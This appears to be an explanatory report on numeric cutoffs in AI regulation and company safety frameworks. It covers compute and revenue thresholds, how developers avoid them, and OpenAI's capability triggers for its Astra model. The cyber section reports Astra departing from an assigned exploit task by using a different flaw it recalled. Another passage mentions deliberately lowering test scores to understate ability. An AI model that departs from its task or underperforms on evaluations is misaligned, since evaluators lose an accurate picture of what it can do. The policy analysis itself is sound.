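# Numeric cutoffs in AI safety policy: how they are chosen and how they are gamed

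## What a numeric cutoff is and where AI policy uses one

A numeric cutoff is a rule under which crossing a stated number changes what someone must do. Speed limits work this way, and so do several of the laws that now govern the largest AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, places no duties on a developer whose largest model was trained with 0.99 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. At 1.01 × 10^26 operations, the developer would have to publish a report on the model by its release and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Both duties appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute. The two training runs differ by about 2 per cent, too little to make one model noticeably more capable than the other.

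Lawyers call a rule that depends on a fixed number a "bright line"; "cutoff" and "line" are shorter names for the same thing. AI safety policy sets cutoffs for amounts of computation, test scores, company revenue, probabilities of harm and board votes.

### The four parts of a line

Every numeric cutoff consists of a metric, a number, a rule for measuring the metric, and a consequence. The metric is the quantity compared with the number. In SB 53 it is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is a total, not a speed, so a small cluster of chips running for a year can reach the same figure as a large one running for a month.

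The cutoff in California's SB 53 is 10^26, and a model has to exceed it. The measuring rule counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer who stops at 0.99 × 10^26 and then uses another 0.02 × 10^26 on fine-tuning has exceeded the cutoff. A developer who starts a run intending to exceed it is a "frontier developer" from the start.

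Under SB 53, the obligations and penalties for a developer that crosses 10^26 depend on its revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A smaller company that crosses 10^26 still has to publish its report, but the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers.

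A developer can get around each part of a cutoff. It can get around the metric by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to gain powerful capabilities with a fraction of the computation, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, point out in *Beyond FLOPs*. It can stop just short of the number, which they also foresee. It can exploit the measuring rule, for instance by booking revenue in a sister company, though SB 53 blocks this by adding affiliates' revenue together. Or it can cross the cutoff and weaken the consequence. Because the developer writes its own framework, it can set loose internal thresholds, comply in full and change little.

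Legislators also change other parts of a rule while keeping its compute figure. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps the figure of 10^26 but has no distillation clause. The same amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

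### Why lawmakers draw lines at all

Instead of setting a numeric cutoff, lawmakers could require developers of dangerous models to take reasonable care. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, set out the trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A highway law can forbid driving above 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, or driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. The legislature does this for a rule before anyone drives, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, so drivers have to guess in the meantime. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to follow and enforce. Rules suit conduct that recurs often, because they are written once and save work each time they are applied, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

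A numeric cutoff produces errors near the line. Under a speed limit of 55, a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road is in violation, while a reckless one doing 50 in fog is not. Kaplow attributed such errors to the simplicity of most rules. A limit that varied with fog and traffic would fit better, but it would be harder to write and follow.

Frontier AI fits the account imperfectly. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations so far, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. With so few models, the savings from applying a cutoff repeatedly are still small, and judged on that alone, a standard might work as well.

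Advance notice is a better argument for a numeric cutoff. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute cutoff gives developers advance notice because they budget for compute, whereas nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who think compute is a poor measure of danger, accept that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty.

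Most AI laws mix numeric cutoffs with standards. State laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk partly by number, as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. They also require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which is a standard. The European Union's AI Act uses a number mainly to determine who has to make the case about a model's classification. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider above the figure can argue that its model does not belong in the class, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties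 apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

### Proxies, and how people respond to lines

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the thing that matters. Training compute is a proxy for dangerous capability, and revenue is a proxy for the resources to carry out expensive duties. Every proxy misclassifies some cases, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect compute thresholds to catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

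A proxy's errors can grow once rules depend on it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down when officials use them for control. Training compute tracks capability fairly well when developers have no reason to keep it low. A rule that imposes duties above 10^26 operations gives them a reason to look for ways to increase capability that the compute count misses.

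Some metrics measure danger more directly but are harder to interpret. A capability trigger is a test result that requires a developer to add safeguards or stop, such as a given score on a test of help with biological weapons. A risk threshold is a stated probability or size of harm above which a regulator or developer will not accept an activity, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a death each year. Cutoffs can also apply to group decisions. A quorum and approval rule sets how many members must take part and how many must agree for a decision to count. For example, a nine-member board might need five members present and four votes in favour.

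How people respond to a cutoff depends on how the burden changes there. At a notch, the total burden jumps. If a framework costs $2 million a year to write and maintain, a frontier developer with revenue of exactly $500 million takes on that whole expense by earning one more dollar. At a kink, only the burden on each further unit changes, as with the EU's fines for providers of general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the higher of the two applies. The maximum therefore stays at €15 million until turnover reaches €500 million, then rises by three cents for each extra euro. Almost all the duties that AI law attaches to compute and revenue are notches, which give people near the line a stronger reason to stay below it than kinks do.

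Such behaviour shows up in data as bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a cutoff compared with what one would expect without the cutoff. If 40 companies reported revenue between $490 million and $500 million and only five reported between $500 million and $510 million, an analyst would suspect that a cutoff at $500 million explained the difference. Bunching alone does not show how the companies ended up below the cutoff, and the law treats the possible ways very differently.

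Avoidance is lawful escape from a rule. A developer who plans a smaller model and stops training at 0.9 × 10^26 operations has avoided the state laws. Evasion is unlawful escape, as when a developer trains with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but records 0.9 × 10^26. Avoision falls between the two and follows the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, a company might train a model to 0.9 × 10^26 operations and hand it to an unaffiliated partner for another 0.3 × 10^26, and each could then argue that only its own share counts. That example also involves structuring, which is splitting one large activity into pieces that each fall below a limit, as when a bank customer breaks up a large cash deposit to keep each part under the reporting limit.

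### The main lines in December 2026

Three American states have adopted the same template for frontier AI law. Illinois became the third on 6 July 2026, and its act adds yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the shared template as a de facto national standard.

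The EU uses two compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text, will usually count as general-purpose. This threshold comes from non-binding guidelines, and the Commission allows exceptions both above and below it. The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself, and the 2026 amendments kept it. A company that modifies another's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

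In the United States, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Reaching that score leads to an invitation to cooperate with the government but creates no obligation, so the cutoff is a bright line only in a loose sense.

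US export controls also use numeric cutoffs for chips. Total processing performance (TPP) is a score based on a chip's peak operations per second and the bit length of those operations. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January sets limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. Chips below both limits, such as Nvidia's H200, can qualify for case-by-case review when the buyer is in China or Macau. Most other license applications still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

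| Line | Metric | Number | What follows from crossing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute, with ability to generate language, images or video | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Cumulative training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission |
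| California SB 53, in force | Training compute, including later modifications | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Morrison Foerster |
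| All three states, large frontier developers | Previous year's gross revenue, with affiliates | More than $500 million | Published safety framework and risk summaries; in Illinois, framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Morrison Foerster |
| Executive Order 14409 | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | Determined by the NSA director | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Federal Register |
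| US chip exports to China and Macau | TPP and total memory bandwidth | TPP of 21,000; 6,500 GB/s | Below both, possible case-by-case review; otherwise, usually presumption of denial | Federal Register |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | Training compute | More than 10^23 FLOP; more than 10^25, or 10^24 with mainly biological data | Notification of certain deals above the lowest figure; prohibition above the higher ones | Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn |
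| Company capability triggers | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Set by each developer | Safeguards under the developer's own framework | AGORA |

Capability triggers began as voluntary commitments, but California's SB 53 gives them some legal force because a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, or 3 per cent of turnover, and the Commission can also restrict the model's access to the market.

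## Choosing a training-compute cutoff

Anyone who sets a training-compute cutoff needs a way to count the operations in a training run. For a large language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training data. In the compute estimate 6 × parameters × tokens, the 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

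Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is about 3.8 times the EU cutoff of 10^25 and 38 per cent of the US cutoff of 10^26. Before training, a developer can also use the formula to calculate how much data would bring a model to a cutoff. A model of this size stays under the EU cutoff if it is trained on no more than 4.1 trillion tokens, and it reaches the US cutoff at about 41 trillion.

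The other method estimates compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak speed. An estimator multiplies that figure by the number of chips, the number of weeks and the share of peak speed achieved in training, which is often around 40 per cent.

Outsiders often lack the figures for either method. In those cases, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise for a regulator to settle a close case. For example, the scores of Qwen-2.5 72B implied 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU cutoff, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

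There is also no agreed standard for which computation to count, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. The EU Act's recitals count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent, and that counting it would force developers who adapt other companies' models to measure again for every version. Their argument has weakened since 2024, because developers now use much more computation for reinforcement learning after pre-training.

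### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the cutoff of 10^26 operations into American policy. Companies training a model above it had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. The order also set a lower cutoff of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both cutoffs applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models companies had to report, as the order required.

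The best account of why the White House chose 10^26 is second-hand. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reports an administration official's explanation that the cutoff would leave out existing models but probably catch the next generation of leading ones. Henshall heard this from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended a briefing on the order. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, then the most capable public model, with a fifth of that amount of compute. Scharre also said that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to report. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary.

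The official's prediction came true in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26, but President Donald Trump had revoked the order a month earlier. When the federal government returned to the subject in June 2026, it replaced compute with the classified cyber benchmark, which agencies had 60 days to develop, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

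State bills continued to use the 10^26 cutoff. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which used it to decide which developers had to test their models for the ability to cause critical harm. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked the bill, and Wiener defended the figure in a letter quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* He wrote that testers had already examined the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that 10^26 was a clear way to exclude models known to lack them. On this reasoning, the cutoff marks the limit of the evidence that models are safe, which is easier to identify than the amount of compute at which they become dangerous.

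Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large and expensive ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same cutoff of 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois copied it. In 2023 no existing model had used that much training compute, and Wiener could point to tests of everything below the cutoff. By the time SB 53 passed, some models had crossed it, so a state that adopts 10^26 today is regulating the current generation of models.

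The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The member states' governments and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, according to the Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They reached a deal in December 2023, weeks after Biden's order, and set the threshold ten times lower than the American one. The threshold is meant to identify models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, used 2.1 × 10^25 operations in training, which is just above the threshold.

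Heim and Koessler apply this difference to the choice of cutoff. A cutoff above the frontier (the largest existing training runs) covers only models whose abilities nobody has yet seen. It burdens few companies but will miss any danger already present. A cutoff at the frontier lets a government check what the leading developers report about their current models. A cutoff below the frontier leaves a wide margin of safety but requires paperwork for many models that turn out to be harmless.

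They also suggest a buffer of roughly a factor of ten, because developers keep finding ways to improve models after training. These improvements can have as much effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If evaluators first saw worrying results at 10^26 operations, a regulator following this advice would set the cutoff at 10^25, in case better methods later produce the same results in models trained with less compute.

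A separate cutoff for biological models is harder to justify. Specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so a cutoff low enough to include them covers many developers. Data quality also matters more for these models, and there is little research on how their abilities grow with compute. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether any compute cutoff made sense for them.

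### Dollars, and the second condition

The tenfold difference between the two figures is easier to judge in money. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that Nvidia H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 40 per cent of a peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes 34.7 million chip-hours, or about 16,000 chips for three months, and costs $69 million. Clark added 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs, which gives about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25.

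Clark predicted from these prices that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected, because very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent $10 million. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 from 12 developers, among them the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral.

SB 1047 also required that a model cost at least $100 million to train. This condition was meant to spare start-ups and academic researchers, since critics led by Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would crush small companies. On Clark's figures, it made almost no difference at first, because a training run of 10^26 operations already cost about $100 million.

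The $100 million threshold would have bought more computation each year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. They price a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million before any allowance for failures, so $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 by late 2026. Since a model had to meet both the cost and compute conditions, the cost threshold would gradually have replaced 10^26 operations as the effective cutoff. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations but for less than $100 million would have fallen outside the law without any vote to raise the compute cutoff.

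Later laws base the cutoff on the company's finances instead. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test of $100 million in spending on compute, but amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced it with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. The negotiations were thus about matching California, and they produced no new calculation of what a small company can afford.

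A revenue test protects small companies more directly than a cost test because it does not depend on the price of chips. It also exempts them from less of the law, since a small company above 10^26 operations avoids only the heavier duties. But a company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train the most capable model in the world and still count as small. LawAI, a legal research institute, prefers compute thresholds combined with other metrics to thresholds based only on the developer. The state laws fit that preference because they use both compute and revenue.

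### Does compute track risk?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, published the best-known case against compute thresholds in July 2024. Hooker found "no clear scientific support" for using them as a proxy for risk, ABC News reports, and called the existing ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker's main argument is that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly.

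Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* gives the reasons in more detail. Two models trained with the same compute can differ in ability because one had better data or a better design. Even equally able models can differ in risk because of what was in the data, how people use them and how much work went into making them safe. For example, one developer might remove virology papers from the training data while another leaves them in, and both might use the same amount of compute.

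Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They connect compute to risk through three correlations: more compute lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, but the other two relationships are much looser. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores jumped. Heim and Koessler therefore accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

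Defenders of compute cutoffs argue that regulators should use them as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, then use the results to decide which safeguards a developer needs. The cruder the metric, the lighter and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. Having to notify the government is a small burden if the model proves harmless, but a ban on release would be a large one, and compute alone could not justify it. The EU uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

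Compute is also practical at this early stage because it gives developers advance notice and is easy to check. The company renting out the chips can confirm the amount without seeing the model. A developer might deliberately lower a model's test score without reducing its real ability, but training with less compute, by the same methods, produces a weaker model. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, told ABC News that compute was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have".

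The filter argument works better for harmless models above the line, which a closer look can release, than for dangerous models below it, which never get that look. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25. The state laws give regulators no such power, so a capable model trained with 0.5 × 10^26 operations stays outside them until a legislature changes the definition. Such models are becoming more likely because training methods are improving and because developers can raise a finished model's performance by giving it more computation when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this use of extra computation as a threat to the whole approach.

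Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear first in the largest runs. This is compatible with Hooker's objection, because an ability can appear first in a very large model and then, a year or two later, in a much smaller one. A compute cutoff that stays near the frontier is therefore a reasonable way to find the first model with a dangerous new ability, but a poor way to keep track of that ability once developers know how to produce it with much less compute.

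### How a fixed number ages

Better training methods weaken a fixed compute cutoff over time by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that pace has held since Biden's order in October 2023, the gain is about four doublings, or a factor of 16. Training that took 10^26 operations then would now take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European cutoff.

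As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more models exceed the cutoff. Law firms now quote their clients the model counts projected in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it much as they had been since 2010. Its low scenario assumes that investment levels off after the computing clusters already under construction, and its high scenario assumes that a single cluster will cost $1 trillion by 2030.

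| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Low scenario | Median | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These figures date from May 2025. At about that time, Epoch AI's list of large models gave estimates above 10^26 for only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and marked the Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative. The projection counts only publicly known models trained from scratch. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 count as one, because the company built R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated each modified version as a new model would cover more models.

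The numbers are larger for the European cutoff of 10^25 operations. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, where Heim and Koessler worked, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Without more staff, each staff member would have three to nine models to oversee, although some older models will have left the market by then.

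Better training methods are a reason to lower the 10^25 cutoff if it stands for a certain level of danger, but growing training runs are a reason to raise it if it stands for the frontier. Heim and Koessler read the EU Act as tracking the frontier, since it compares a model with "the most advanced" ones and names no date for the comparison. On either reading, they say, a regulator might raise the cutoff after learning that the models above it are harmless, or lower it if society is slow to build defences.

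### The European argument over raising the line

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, which it can do through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. In a January 2025 document, the French government asked the Commission to have a new threshold in place by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*).

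That spring Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, gave a statement to the law firm Pinsent Masons for its article *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Regnier acknowledged that many models had probably passed the threshold and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Regnier concluded that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should add benchmarks of what models can do. Pinsent Masons observed that raising the threshold would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, while lowering it would recognise what DeepSeek had achieved.

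By July 2025, Germany had joined France in pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A threshold of 10^26 operations would benefit France by exempting two models from the French company Mistral, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI lists at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also wanted the threshold revised, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider reform of digital rules.

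The Commission had still not committed itself in April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens more models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. Bertuzzi described the choice as one between keeping up with the market and giving companies a predictable rule. The amendments that the EU adopted the following month left the threshold at 10^25, and in August the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties attached to it. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the figure. A model trained today with as much compute as GPT-4, a 2023 system, therefore still exceeds the threshold for the stricter rules.

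## Choosing a test score that triggers safeguards

Compute cutoffs are used to choose which models to examine more closely, and capability triggers then determine which duties apply based on the findings. To set a capability trigger, a developer names a harm, describes the ability that would let someone cause it, builds a test as a proxy for that ability and picks a score. The developer then adds a margin because tests tend to understate what a model can do.

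### From a harm to a score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that the company published with the model on 3 September, gives a full example of this chain. The harm is an attack with a known biological agent. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, a model counts as "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating such a threat. OpenAI suspects that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, so it runs four tests of the knowledge that people normally pick up by doing experiments and finding out why they failed.

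For three of the tests, the cutoff is the 80th-percentile expert score, which is higher than about 80 per cent of the experts scored. On a virology test from the non-profit SecureBio, 36 virologists averaged 22.1 per cent and the 78th percentile was 30.8 per cent, which OpenAI rounded to 31 per cent. The remaining test has a cutoff of 80 per cent, which OpenAI derived from the most common expert answer to each question.

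The reasoning is easy to follow, but the cutoffs depend on few people. Only 12 experts took the TroubleshootingBench test, so its cutoff is close to the third-best score, and a different dozen experts might have produced a different cutoff. Beating experts on a written test is also only indirect evidence of how much a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies of this help may change its conclusion.

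OpenAI treats all its scores as lower bounds, since better prompting, further training or more time might bring out abilities that its testers missed. Astra also declines many questions about dangerous biology, which lowers its scores, but someone who got around the refusals would get the answers. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test for "High" in biology | Questions | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
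|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published laboratory procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test depended on how refusals were scored. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, ten short of the cutoff, but counting its 16 refusals as correct raised the total to 54. In its own tests, SecureBio leaves out refused questions, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, also above the cutoff.

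Astra scored above the cutoff on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Without those two, Astra was above the cutoff on one test and below it on the other, so the decision was based more on caution than on the number of cutoffs Astra passed.

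Cutoffs are harder to set when there is no human score to copy. OpenAI's next level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat. One of its tests asks a model to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. A simple existing tool scores 0.288 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, and OpenAI chose 0.600 as the cutoff on the advice of experts inside and outside the company. Astra scored 0.528. For three newer tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and admitted each time that setting a threshold was "difficult". Astra stayed below all four cutoffs, but they are based on much weaker evidence than the expert scores used for High.

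### Triggers written in words

Most companies describe in words the kind of model that triggers safeguards, and use test scores as evidence of whether a model fits the description. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-evaluation group METR, compares the policies of 12 companies and finds this arrangement in most of them. The three best-known policies differ in how much they use numbers.

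| Policy | Numeric triggers | Verbal triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Automated research: replacing research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Part of the Critical level in AI self-improvement: a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Individual tests have "indicative" cutoffs | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity; High, and the rest of Critical, in AI self-improvement | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
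| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | None | Levels for weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, AI research and loss of control | An "appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its numeric cutoffs for AI systems that do AI research. A model meets the trigger if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic gives no calculation for choosing five. The trigger also applies if AI progress reaches double its expected rate and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wants this condition to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

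"Double" here means two years of progress in one. Suppose that each year developers normally use three times as much compute and make their methods three times as efficient. Effective compute, which is the amount of compute adjusted for better methods, then grows ninefold a year. Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. To tell whether the rate has doubled, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

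Crossing an Anthropic trigger also has weaker consequences than it used to. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next trigger or already had the stronger safeguards. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that meets the automated-research trigger.

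Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no numeric triggers. A model reaches the critical level for cyber attacks when it gives attackers enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". To leave a margin, Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly before the critical levels. These thresholds may draw on test results or expert opinion. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a copy of Google's safety summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

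When a model sets off an alert, Google can respond by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the alert came too early, but it also lets Google choose the threshold after seeing the score. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the April changes but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

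### How OpenAI decided that Astra was "Critical"

Astra's cyber assessment used a trigger defined in words, with no pass mark. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members all name cyber attacks as a key risk. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) concedes that such thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate.

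On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Without waiting for a firm answer, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, a system that acts on its own.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at its lowest reasoning setting. Astra might have learned about the flaws during training, which makes the score less informative. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another published flaw and used that one to take control.

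OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. But both tests started from known flaws, whereas the Critical level is about finding unknown ones in real systems.

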